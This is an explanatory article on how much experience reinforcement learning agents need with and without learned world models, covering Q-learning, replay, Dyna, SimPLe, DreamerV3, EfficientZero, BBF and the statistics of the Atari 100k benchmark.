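# How much experience reinforcement learning agents need with and without a learned model

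## What counts as experience and what counts as a model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a real one. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a numerical score for the result. Nobody tells the agent which actions are correct, so it has to learn from many trials how to behave in a way that earns a high total score.

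A model-free agent learns which actions lead to reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict what its actions will lead to, and uses those predictions to generate extra training data or to compare courses of action before acting. Researchers have traditionally expected model-based agents to need less experience. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) mention this expectation in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, but add that when they wrote, model-free agents had better results on tasks with images as input. Does learning without a model take more experience, and if so, where does the difference matter?

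### States, rewards and action values

In each environment step, the agent starts in a state, picks one action, and gets back a reward and the next state. These four things make up a transition, which is the unit of experience. An episode is a run of transitions from a starting state to an end, such as one game. In an Atari game, the action is a joystick move and the reward is the change in score. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) treats the state as something the agent computes from its past observations. Sometimes the latest screen is enough, and sometimes the agent needs a memory of earlier ones.

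A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. A good policy produces a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones given less weight. The return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. DreamerV3, the model-based agent described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses a γ of 0.997, so a reward about 230 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

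The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent with correct action values can simply choose the action with the highest value, without working out where each action leads. While it is still learning, it also takes a random action now and then to find out about actions it rates low. An action value is itself a prediction, but it predicts only the total reward that should follow, not the events along the way.

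Q-learning, a model-free method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values from transitions. After each step the agent corrects one entry in its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The outer brackets contain the difference between the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and the old estimate, Q(s, a), which both estimate the same quantity. The target is better informed by one step because it includes the reward the agent received, which is why the method is called "one-step" Q-learning. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the target. At 0 the agent ignores the new information, and at 1, as *Recursive Backwards Q-Learning in Deterministic Environments* (2024) explains, the target replaces the old estimate.

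The update uses the next state that occurred, so it needs no estimate of how likely each possible next state is. This allows a smaller table. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) compare a value table, which has an entry for every state and action, with a table of transition estimates, which has one for every state, action and possible next state. For ten states and two actions, that is 20 entries against 200. When the states are screens, neither table is feasible, and a neural network replaces the value table. The network turns the observation into a latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises what the agent has observed, and computes action values from it.

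### Experience, computation and final skill

Sample efficiency is how well an agent performs after a fixed amount of interaction with the real environment, regardless of how much computation it uses. Only these interactions count as experience. An agent can learn repeatedly from past transitions stored in a replay buffer, or run a world model (a learned predictor of next states and rewards) for any length of time, without adding to its experience. Van Hasselt and colleagues use "learning" only for updates that depend on newly observed data, and "planning" for improving predictions or behaviour through computation alone.

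An agent can take far more steps in its learned model than in the real environment. SimPLe, an early model-based Atari agent, took 102,400 steps in each real game, about two hours of play, and 15.2 million steps in its world model, according to van Hasselt and colleagues. That is roughly 150 generated steps for each real one. Generating so many steps to save real ones may not be worthwhile for a computer game, which also takes little compute to run, but it may be very worthwhile for a robot whose gears wear out with use.

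Extra computation does not reliably buy sample efficiency, however. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, gave three versions of one model-free agent, BBF, the same 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games. They scored each version by the mean of the middle half of its runs, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. Plain BBF reached 0.84. An ensemble of five such networks reached 0.96 and used about eight times the processor hours. A single network widened to a similar size used fourteen times the hours and fell to 0.72. The experience was equal throughout, so the differences in score are differences in sample efficiency, and the cost in hours is a separate column in the accounts. (These runs made two learning updates per environment step, a replay ratio of 2. BBF does best at 8, so 0.84 understates it.)

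An agent's final score does not show how much experience it needed. DQN, an early agent that combined Q-learning with a deep network, reached a median score of 96% of the human level after 200 million frames per game. EfficientZero, the model-based agent of Ye and colleagues, finished at about the same level with one five-hundredth of the data. Its median was 109%, though its mean was somewhat lower than DQN's (194% against 220%). Using a model does not guarantee that an agent will need little data. Ye and colleagues point to MuZero and DreamerV2 as model-based agents that outperformed humans on Atari only after large amounts of play.

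### A corridor of ten states

A small example shows where an agent wastes experience. Ten states are in a row, numbered 1 to 10, and the agent can step left or right in each. Stepping right from state 10 ends the episode and gives a reward of 1. Every other step gives a reward of 0. All action values start at 0, and the learning rate is 1. To keep the counting simple, suppose the agent happens to step right every time.

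In the first episode, the agent's first nine updates change nothing, because each sets a value to 0 + γ × 0. The tenth sets the value of "right" in state 10 to 1. In the second episode, the agent raises the value of "right" in state 9 to γ, because state 10 now has a value of 1. The value in state 8 stays at 0 until the third episode, because the agent updated it one step earlier, when state 9 still had a value of 0. The effect of the reward moves back one state per episode, and it has reached state 1 by the end of the tenth episode, after 100 steps of experience.

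Now suppose the agent stores the ten transitions of its first episode and replays them from last to first. It sets the value of state 10 to 1, then state 9 to γ, then state 8 to γ², and so on until the tenth update sets state 1 to γ⁹. These are the values it would have reached after ten episodes without replay, but it has walked the corridor only once. The agent could get the same result by learning a model from that one walk. Once the model predicts that "right" in state 9 leads to state 10, and likewise for the other states, the agent can make the same ten updates from those predictions.

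The agent wasted the other nine episodes because of the order of its updates and because it used each transition once and then discarded it. Lee, Choi and Chung (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update*, identify these two faults in plain Q-learning and illustrate them on a chain of four states with one stored episode of five transitions. Five backward updates are enough to find the best path. An agent that draws stored transitions at random needs more than 40 updates to be nearly sure of finding it. Random replay therefore needs more computation than a backward sweep, but no more experience. *ReversedQ* (2026) identifies the same problem in a more recent algorithm, in which each forward update uses a later value that is still out of date.

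The gap can be very large on harder problems. Chang and Bansal ran a model-free learner on nine standard problems from software verification, in which the value to learn is the probability of reaching a goal. In one, firewire, the goal is 76 steps from the start. With updates in forward order, the learner had made no progress at the start state after 280 million samples, although every episode reached the goal. With the same updates in reverse order, the learner was still model-free but had the exact answer within 215 samples. The forward version was slower than the corridor's learner would be, because it averaged all its past targets, while the corridor's learner overwrites them.

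A backward sweep replays past experience, so it cannot shorten the initial search for the reward. An agent that chooses each step by coin toss needs 110 steps on average to get out of the corridor for the first time. Backward learning also needs far more data when success depends on chance. Chang and Bansal obtained exact answers quickly on problems where the best policy always succeeds, so one success is enough to determine its value. On a problem where the best policy succeeds half the time, their backward learner needed about ten million samples to get within one percentage point, because a single episode provides little information about the odds. With neural networks, an overestimate at one screen spreads to neighbouring screens because they look alike, and a strict backward sweep compounds the error. Lee and colleagues had to blend each value passed back with the old estimate to correct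 this, and their agent then matched DQN's mean score on 49 Atari games with 5% of the frames DQN used.

In the corridor example, the model and the buffer do equally well because they contain the same ten facts. But the agent never stepped left, so its buffer has no entry for "left" in state 6. A model that generalises from other corridors, or from a few left steps elsewhere in this one had the agent taken any, could still predict the result, though the prediction may be wrong. If a learned model saves more practice than replay does, the extra saving has to come mostly from predictions about states and actions the agent has not tried.

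### Where prediction enters an agent

The word "model" covers several uses of prediction, and an agent may have one without the others.

Prediction can be used purely as an auxiliary training signal. The network predicts its own latent state a few steps ahead, and the penalty for mistakes (a self-predictive loss) shapes the latent state from which it computes action values. This gives the network much more feedback than reward alone. A reward is one number, and often zero, while a latent state has, as Ye and colleagues note, at least a few hundred dimensions, and the network can learn from its error in each of them at every step. This can help a good deal when the input is screens, but it would do nothing in the corridor, because a table has no latent state to improve.

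A predictor can also generate training data. The agent starts from a state that really occurred, uses its world model to generate a sequence of further states and rewards, called an imagined rollout, and learns from the sequence as though it had happened. DreamerV3 trains its policy entirely on such rollouts. The backward sweep through a learned model in the corridor is another example of training on generated data.

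In look-ahead search, the agent chooses each move by running possible action sequences through the model and comparing where they end up. In the corridor, an agent with a model of both moves but no action values could find the reward from state 1 by checking all 1,024 sequences of ten moves, exactly one of which reaches it. This takes a lot of computation, and the agent has to repeat it at the next state unless it stores the result. Practical agents therefore search selectively and use learned values instead of simulating the end of each sequence.

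Three agents that recur in comparisons of model-free and model-based learning combine these uses differently. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is model-free, and Feigenbaum and colleagues list a self-predictive loss as one of its components.

| Agent | Auxiliary training signal | Imagined training data | Look-ahead search when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | Yes: predicts its own later latent states | No | No |
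| DreamerV3 | Yes: learning to predict shapes the latent state that the policy reads | Yes | No |
| EfficientZero | Yes: predicted latent states must match the real ones | In part: search in the model supplies training targets for real states | Yes |

All three learn to predict, so comparing BBF with EfficientZero does not isolate the effect of prediction. If EfficientZero scored higher, the result would not show which of its uses of the model was responsible.

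### A model in training, foresight in play

DreamerV3's row in the table is surprising because Hafner and colleagues describe the agent as improving by "imagining future scenarios", but it does this only during training. They state that in the real environment it samples its actions from the policy network "without lookahead planning". Part of the world model still runs during play to compress observations into a latent state, but the agent does not use it to try out candidate actions. Much like BBF, it chooses each action by a trained response to the current state.

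Foresight, or predicting the consequences of candidate actions before choosing among them, is thus separate from learning with a model. An agent can also have foresight while learning its action values without a model. In a small maze of four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues had an agent learn its action values by ordinary Q-learning, a model-free method, using only real steps. The agent also learned a table of where each action leads from each state, and it searched that table to a fixed depth before each move. With deeper search, it reached the goal in fewer steps over 100 episodes.

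The claim that an agent can be competent without predicting consequences only where practice is easy to get has two possible meanings, which need to be tested separately. It may mean that an agent without a world model needs more practice to become good, and DreamerV3's results are evidence on that. It may instead mean that an agent has to look ahead when it acts to do well on tasks it has practised little. DreamerV3 cannot support this second meaning because it never looks ahead when it acts, and any task it learns from little practice is evidence against it.

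## How the Atari 100k benchmark measures learning from two hours of play

In the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent practises each of 26 Atari games for 100,000 environment steps, and researchers then measure how well it plays. It learns every game from scratch and sees only the screen. At each step it picks one joystick move, which the emulator (the program that runs the old console's games) repeats for four frames. This gives the agent 400,000 frames per game, or 111 minutes of play at 60 frames a second. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe with a budget of 102,400 steps, which later researchers rounded down to 100,000.

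By the same conversion, DQN's older budget of 200 million frames per game is 926 hours, or more than five weeks of nonstop play. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the benchmark's two-hour limit as 400,000 steps because it counts frames.

### From 26 scores to one number

A point is worth more in some games than in others, so researchers rescale each score before they average. The human-normalised score is

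(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play thus gets 0 and the human reference player gets 1. The scores that Wang and colleagues published for EfficientZero V2, their successor to EfficientZero, show how widely the results can vary:

| Game | Random | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,557.7 | 0.19 |
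| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 99.8 | 0.001 |

In Breakout, the human player beat random play by only 28.8 points, so the agent's lead over random play is nearly 14 times the human's. In Private Eye, the human beat random play by almost 70,000 points, so the agent's lead of 75 points is only about 0.1% of the human's.

The simplest summary is the mean over the 26 games. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 2.43 for EfficientZero V2, and Breakout contributes 13.8 / 26, or 0.53, which is more than a fifth of it. However, the 26 scores they list average 2.68, and their median is 1.23, not the 1.29 given in the paper. The same calculation reproduces the paper's mean for BBF. Breakout's contribution is 0.53 in either case. Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing together supply two thirds of the total of the listed scores. The agent scores below the human reference in 11 of the 26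 games, even though its mean is above 2.

The median has the opposite fault. With 26 games, it is the average of the 13th and 14th highest scores, and the other 24 affect it only through whether they fall above or below those two. EfficientZero V2 could play its twelve worst games at random without changing its median.

The interquartile mean (IQM), used for the BBF scores in the previous section, averages only the middle half of all runs, pooled over all games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) argues for using it on Atari, where a few runs with unusually high scores can raise the mean well above an agent's typical performance. Wang and colleagues list one average per game, not the separate runs, so their results allow only a rough version of the IQM. Without its six best and six worst games, EfficientZero V2 averages 1.30, about half its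 full mean.

The IQM discards the lowest quarter of scores, which includes games like Private Eye, so even an IQM above 1 doesn't show how an agent did there. The optimality gap includes those scores. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, and a score above 1 counts as no shortfall, so success in Breakout cannot make up for failure in Alien. An agent that reached the human score in every run of every game would have a gap of 0. EfficientZero V2 has a gap of 0.34, calculated from its average score in each game. Calculating the gap from separate runs would give the same or a larger figure, because a run above 1 can offset a run below 1 when the two are averaged.

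### How many runs a comparison needs

Two training runs of the same agent on the same game can end with very different scores. The network starts from random weights, and the agent's early random moves affect what it learns from. With only two hours of practice, the agent may have little time to recover from a poor start. Even so, most papers on Atari 100k before 2021 reported three or five runs per game.

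In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how far such small samples can mislead. They took five published agents, all built on Rainbow, a model-free successor to DQN, and trained each one 100 times on all 26 games. After each run, they recorded the agent's average score over 100 further episodes, which do not count as practice. They then repeatedly drew small random sets from the 100 runs to see what a paper with so few runs might have reported.

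The medians varied so much from one set of runs to another that some published comparisons probably ranked agents in the wrong order. DER and OTR, for example, are two versions of Rainbow tuned for small budgets. The published medians put OTR ahead, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. Small samples also bias the median, upward for some agents and downward for others. The expected median for SPR, an ancestor of BBF, changed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, which is more than a third of SPR's improvement over the rival agent DrQ.

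Researchers commonly assumed that 20 or 30 runs were enough to compare agents. Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing medians takes 50 to 100, which few groups can manage. They also simulated repeating an experiment with the same agent but different runs. Even with 100 runs each time, the two medians could differ by 20%.

The IQM is much steadier than the median. When the number of runs increased from 3 to 100, SPR's expected IQM changed by 0.006 and its expected median by 0.05. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the IQM with an interval. Researchers compute the interval by redrawing the runs within each game many times at random, allowing repeats, recalculating the IQM each time, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. On Atari 100k, these intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. A lead of a few hundredths between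 two agents, each with three runs per game and no interval, is therefore weak evidence that one learns faster.

More runs do not make a comparison fair when two papers score their agents differently. The CURL paper evaluated its agent ten times during training and reported the highest score. An agent's performance rises and falls as it trains, so the highest of ten scores is usually above the last one. CURL appeared to beat DER, an agent that had not been scored this way. When Agarwal and colleagues also took DER's highest score, it was far above CURL's published result, and with both agents scored normally, DER did better. The SUNRISE paper tried eight settings in each game and reported the best result for each, which explains much of its agent's apparent lead over DER.

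### Which games, and how predictable they are

Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games by keeping those in which either SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play after 100,000 steps. This rule probably removed many games in which an agent rarely finds a reward by chance, because two hours of mostly random moves would teach it nothing. Montezuma's Revenge, for example, is not on the list. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) mentions it as an exploration problem that has been very hard for deep reinforcement learning. The filter was not strict, though, since EfficientZero V2 still scored near zero in Private Eye. Still, Atari 100k mainly measures how quickly an agent improves once it has some reward to learn from, and much less how quickly it finds one.

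Developers also test their designs repeatedly on these 26 games. This testing helps determine the agent's final settings but doesn't count towards the two hours. A good score might therefore reflect choices that suit only these games.

An agent could also, in principle, succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, because the Atari console is deterministic and the same moves from the same start produce the same game. Play is less predictable for an agent that sees only the last few frames. In Kung Fu Master, an example given by Kaiser and colleagues, the screen looks the same each time the player has beaten a group of opponents, but different opponents follow. Atari 100k does not use sticky actions, a more direct remedy in which the emulator has a 25% chance at each step of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating the previous action. With sticky actions, a sequence of ten moves, each different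 from the one before, would be carried out unaltered only about 6% of the time.

In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested BBF for both problems by training it with sticky actions for two hours a game on all 55 games of the standard Atari collection, 29 of which are outside the benchmark. The sticky actions made no significant difference. Kaiser and colleagues had found that SimPLe's scores with sticky actions were also close to its scores without them in most games. Memorised sequences therefore cannot account for much of what these two agents learned.

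BBF scored lower on the full set of 55 games because the 29 additional games are harder. They were even harder for DQN. On both groups of games, BBF after two hours roughly matched DQN after 500 times as much data, or 926 hours. (Elsewhere the paper compares BBF with DQN at 256 hours, which does not fit the factor of 500.) When Schwarzer and colleagues removed BBF's components one at a time, scores generally fell more on the 29 new games than on the original 26. If they had fitted the design too closely to the benchmark, scores on the new games should have fallen less.

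Sticky actions add only a little randomness, however. The game still carries out the agent's chosen action three times out of four, and repeating the previous action for one step seldom ruins a game. Atari 100k does not test agents on outcomes as uncertain as those in Chang and Bansal's problem where even the best policy fails half the time.

### What "human-level efficiency" compares

Schwarzer and colleagues subtitled the BBF paper "Human-level Atari with human-level efficiency" because BBF's IQM passes 1 after about two hours of play, the same amount of practice a professional game tester had before researchers recorded the human scores. "Human-level" refers to this IQM, which averages only the middle half of the runs. According to the paper, no agent had yet reached the human score in all 26 games without far more than two hours of data.

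According to *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017), the human scores in the original DQN study came from one professional tester employed by DeepMind. The tester practised each game for two hours, and DeepMind then averaged the tester's scores over 20 further episodes. Many papers call this average the score of an average human. It does not measure how long a person needs to reach that score.

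Tsividis and colleagues recruited people online to each play one of four Atari games, which they had not played before, for at least 15 minutes. The researchers told them only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. Frostbite had 71 players, and Venture, Amidar and Stargunner had 18 or 19 each. Players beat the score of random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes, they had passed the score that DDQN, an improved version of DQN, reached after 25 million frames, or 116 hours of play. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score it reached after 926 hours. In every game except Amidar, they reached the professional tester's level within the 15 minutes.

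The last of these results is less certain because Tsividis and colleagues plotted each player's highest score so far, while the tester's score is an average over 20 episodes. This gives the players the same kind of advantage that CURL had over DER, so the typical player probably needed longer than the curves indicate. The difference in scoring is much less likely to explain the players' lead over DDQN at 116 hours, since they established that lead in minutes.

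Some of this speed comes from information that people can absorb without playing. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, people averaged 356 in their first game. Another group read the game's instruction manual beforehand and averaged 1,848. A third group watched someone else play for 86 seconds and averaged 1,144, about the same as EfficientZero V2 after two hours of play (1,136). BBF scores higher, at 2,385. These comparisons are rough because the people and the agents played under different conditions.

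Tsividis and colleagues suggest that players used the manual to build a model of how the game works, because the manual contained no moves to copy. That is plausible, but players also learn the goal from a manual, and knowing the goal would help even a player who did not look ahead.

People also know a lot before they see any manual. Dubey and colleagues tried to measure how much this knowledge helps. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids enemies to fetch a key and open a door. They then redrew it to remove familiar visual cues, keeping the layout and the shortest solution the same. Each version was played by 120 new people, who were told to finish quickly but were not told the goal.

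| What the version changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
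| Plain blocks everywhere, most of them meaningless | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

With everything hidden, people needed about eleven times as long as in the original game, and they moved almost at random. Many gave up, so the 20-minute figure may leave out some of the slowest players. Players still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves the player left. When Dubey and colleagues rotated gravity or reversed the keys in the otherwise normal game, players took about three minutes with either change.

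To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on similarly redrawn versions of a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were, or which surfaces would support the player made no significant difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge of these things. It needed about twice as many steps only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network treats similar patterns similarly from the start.

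The two studies' results on disguising objects seem to conflict. Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds and fish in Frostbite and found no significant effect on first-game scores, while replacing objects with plain blocks in the platform game more than doubled the finishing time. But the blurred Frostbite still showed recognisable water, ice and igloos, and nobody would guess that its birds push the player around. A picture of a key next to a picture of a door is a much better clue to what to do. Both groups concluded that knowing what particular objects are matters less than broader expectations, such as that distinct shapes are objects worth investigating.

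Kaiser and colleagues motivated SimPLe with the idea that people may learn Atari games quickly because they can predict what their actions will do. The platform game complicates this explanation, because players of the hardest version took eleven times as long as players of the original, though they were presumably just as able to learn and use predictions. If prediction helps people learn quickly, it helps far more when they already know what to expect of keys, ladders and empty space. An agent in Atari 100k starts without that knowledge whether or not it learns a model, so the two-hour budget is a fairer basis for comparing agents with each other than with people.

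Prior knowledge of this kind may not explain the whole difference either. In the smaller game, 40 people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures, and another 40 needed about 6,500 with the pictures changed. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases, roughly 1,300 times as many as the first group and 600 times as many as the second. However, the second group still knew about gravity, the controls and games in general.

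## Training on experience generated by a learned model

An agent with a world model can train on steps that the model generates, without taking them in the environment. The idea goes back to Dyna, an agent design that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990.

### The Dyna loop

Dyna-Q, the simplest form of Dyna, adds a model to Q-learning. After each real step, the agent updates the value of the action it took and records the resulting reward and next state in a table, which is its model. Before the next real step, it makes a fixed number of extra updates. For each one, it picks a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, looks up the recorded result, and applies the Q-learning rule as though the step had just happened.

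When the agent first reaches the end of the ten-state corridor, only the value of state 10 is correct. If the agent picks states at random for its extra updates, each update has a one-in-ten chance of landing on the state whose value can be corrected next, so correcting the other nine values takes about 90 updates. With ten extra updates per real step, the agent usually has all ten values correct around its second walk, compared with ten walks without a model.

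Agents that learn from screen images replace the table with a neural network and chain its predictions into rollouts of many steps. They also tend to work in larger batches, collecting real steps with the current policy, fitting the world model to the stored data, and training the policy on rollouts before returning to the real environment.

The agent has to keep collecting experience in the real game because an improved policy reaches states that the old one never reached, and the model has no data on those states. Training in a model also favours any action for which the model wrongly predicts a reward. When the agent tries that action in the real game, it doesn't receive the reward, and the new transition helps to correct the model.

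### SimPLe: practice inside predicted video

SimPLe was the first Dyna-style agent to learn a wide range of Atari games from two hours of play. An earlier one, Dyna-DQN, had played six games, and Kaiser and colleagues estimate that SimPLe beat it in three of the four games they compared.

Its world model is a network that takes the last four frames, shrunk to 105 × 80 pixels, and the chosen action, and predicts the next frame and the reward. Most of an Atari screen is unchanging background, which can dominate the training, so Kaiser and colleagues ignored any pixel for which the network already gave the right colour a probability above 97%. They found this crucial, and suspect that it works by focusing the training on small objects such as the ball in Pong.

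The last four frames do not always determine the next one, as when new opponents appear in Kung Fu Master. A network that must predict a single frame tends to blur the possibilities together. SimPLe's network first draws a string of random bits from a learned distribution, and different bits produce different, sharp frames.

SimPLe begins with 6,400 random steps in the real game. It then runs 15 cycles of training the world model, training the policy and collecting another 6,400 real steps, which brings the total to 102,400 real steps. To train the policy, 16 copies of it play inside the model, each for 50 steps, or about three seconds of game time. Each copy starts from a real state picked at random from the replay buffer. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a model-free algorithm, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A normal cycle repeats this 1,000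 times, generating 16 × 50 × 1,000 = 800,000 steps. Two cycles are twice as long and the last is three times as long, so the 15 cycles generate 15.2 million steps in total.

Training on generated frames was slow because the model took about 32 milliseconds to produce each one, compared with about 0.4 milliseconds for the real emulator. At the model's speed, 15.2 million frames take more than five days.

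Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow, which they had tuned for a budget of a million steps. Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to match SimPLe's score in more than half of the games, and more than ten times as many in Freeway. After other researchers retuned Rainbow for SimPLe's smaller budget, the two agents performed about equally, with each scoring higher in 13 games.

SimPLe still played poorly by human standards. The game scores that Hafner and colleagues list for it give a mean human-normalised score of 0.33 and a median of 0.13. It exceeded the human reference score in only one game, Crazy Climber. Its results also varied widely between runs. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, five runs averaged 12.8 with a standard deviation of 17.

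In some of the failures, the video model dropped objects from the frames it predicted. The bullets in Atlantis and Battle Zone are so small that they tended to vanish. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and cars keep knocking back a chicken that moves at random. Once the agent had seen a few crossings, the model could reproduce them and the policy learned to cross. In some runs the agent probably saw too few, and the chicken disappeared from the predicted screen when it got too far up. One of the resulting policies moved the chicken to the second lane and kept it there until a car hit it.

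SimPLe's advantage also depended on how many real steps it was given. It did poorly with 20,000 and almost as well with 50,000 as with 100,000. By 500,000 steps, PPO trained on the real game had caught up. Kaiser and colleagues note that model-based agents commonly learn faster at first but reach lower final scores than model-free agents.

### DreamerV3's world model

DreamerV3 does not generate frames during its rollouts. It predicts its own latent state, which is much smaller than a screen. The latent state has two parts. One is a memory, hₜ, which a recurrent network updates at every step. The other, zₜ, is a set of discrete codes that describes the current screen xₜ:

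- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) updates the memory from the previous state and action.
- zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ) draws the codes when the agent can see the screen.
- ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ) draws them when it cannot, from the memory alone.

The agent uses q in the real game and p in a rollout, where it has no screen to observe. Other networks take hₜ and zₜ as input and predict the reward rₜ, the screen, and whether the episode continues (cₜ, which is 1 or 0). The predicted screen is used only to train the model.

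Hafner and colleagues train all of these networks together on stored sequences of real play. The loss, which training tries to reduce, has three terms:

loss = prediction + dynamics + 0.1 × representation

- prediction = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- dynamics = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])
- representation = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])

The prediction term is large when the latent state lacks the information needed to reconstruct the screen, the reward or the end of an episode. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and sg marks the one that training holds fixed in each term. The dynamics term therefore moves p, the prediction made without seeing the screen, towards the codes that the agent drew after seeing it. The representation term, at a tenth of the weight, moves the codes towards the prediction, which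 makes them easier to predict.

The network could make its codes perfectly predictable by storing no information in them. To prevent this, both terms have a minimum value of 1. Once the two distributions are close enough to reach this minimum, only the prediction term still has an effect, and it favours codes that contain useful information.

Hafner and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the agent on 14 tasks. In one, the error in reconstructing the screen no longer shaped the latent state, and in the other, the errors in predicting reward and value no longer did. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, so part of the model's benefit may come from the latent state it produces, separately from anything the rollouts add.

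### Learning from one second of imagined play

DreamerV3 learns its behaviour with two further networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return from each latent state. Each rollout starts from a stored real state and lasts 15 steps, during which the actor chooses the actions and the world model predicts the results. At four frames per step, this is one second of play.

The critic's training target combines the predicted rewards with the critic's own estimates of what comes later:

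Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁)

At the last state of the rollout, R is the critic's estimate. (The paper prints vₜ inside the brackets, but the index here follows from its definition of the return.) If λ were 0, the target would extend only one step ahead, as in Q-learning, and if it were 1, the target would use all the predicted rewards and the critic's estimate only at the end. DreamerV3 sets λ to 0.95.

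With a discount factor of 0.997, the next 15 rewards have only 4.4% of the total weight of all future rewards, so the critic has to supply the value of anything more than a second away. It learns about distant rewards as the agent in the corridor did, by passing values backwards, but a single rollout can move a value back 15 steps. The critic also trains on stored real sequences, at a lower weight.

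The actor's loss is

−Σ [ sg((Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)) × ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + ηH ]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the actor gives to the action it took. If the action led to a higher return than the critic expected, training makes it more likely, and otherwise less likely. S is the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, and dividing by it lets one setting serve games with small scores and games with huge ones. H measures how random the policy is, and the small weight η (0.0003) keeps the agent exploring.

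With its published settings on Atari 100k, DreamerV3 trains on 1,920 imagined steps for each real one, assuming that every stored state in an update starts a rollout. Each update uses 16 stored sequences of 64 steps, or 1,024 real states, and 15-step rollouts from all of them give 1,024 × 15 = 15,360 imagined steps. DreamerV3 trains on 128 stored steps for every new environment step, so it makes one update every 1,024 / 128 = 8 environment steps. The whole run therefore has 12,500 updates and 192 million imagined steps. Hafner and colleagues call the 128 a replay ratio. Counted in updates per environment step, the ratio is one eighth, while BBF does best at 8.

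This is roughly 13 times SimPLe's ratio, yet a run takes a tenth of a day on an A100 graphics processor, compared with five days for SimPLe. The run is shorter because predicting a latent state takes much less computation than predicting an image.

### DreamerV3's scores

The latest version of the DreamerV3 paper gives these results after two hours of play per game:

| Agent | Type | Mean | Median | A100 days per game |
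|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | Video model | 0.33 | 0.13 | 5.0 |
| SPR | Model-free | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| TWM | Transformer world model | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| IRIS | Transformer world model | 1.05 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent world model | 1.25 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

DreamerV3 has the highest mean, but TWM has a slightly higher median. Three of the 26 games (Boxing, Krull and Up N Down) account for more than half of DreamerV3's mean, and DreamerV3 beats the human reference in seven games.

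EfficientZero's mean of 1.94 and median of 1.09 are well above all of these. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the *Nature* version of the paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that EfficientZero holds the record. They claim only that DreamerV3 beats the best remaining methods, excluding EfficientZero because it restarts levels early to get more varied data. IRIS also restarts levels early, and every agent in the table except SimPLe and DreamerV3 receives information about lost lives. These differences may make DreamerV3 look somewhat worse than it is. On the other hand, the comparison includes SPR as its strongest model-free agent but omits BBF, a much stronger descendant of SPR that appeared two years before the *Nature* article.

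DreamerV3 scored 0 in Freeway, where SimPLe averaged 17, probably because it never got the chicken across. Training on thousands of imagined steps doesn't help if the model's training data contains no reward. DreamerV3 scored only 10 in Breakout and −4 in Pong, while IRIS scored 84 and 15. Both games depend on a ball a few pixels wide, which hardly affects the reconstruction error, so the latent state may not have encoded it.

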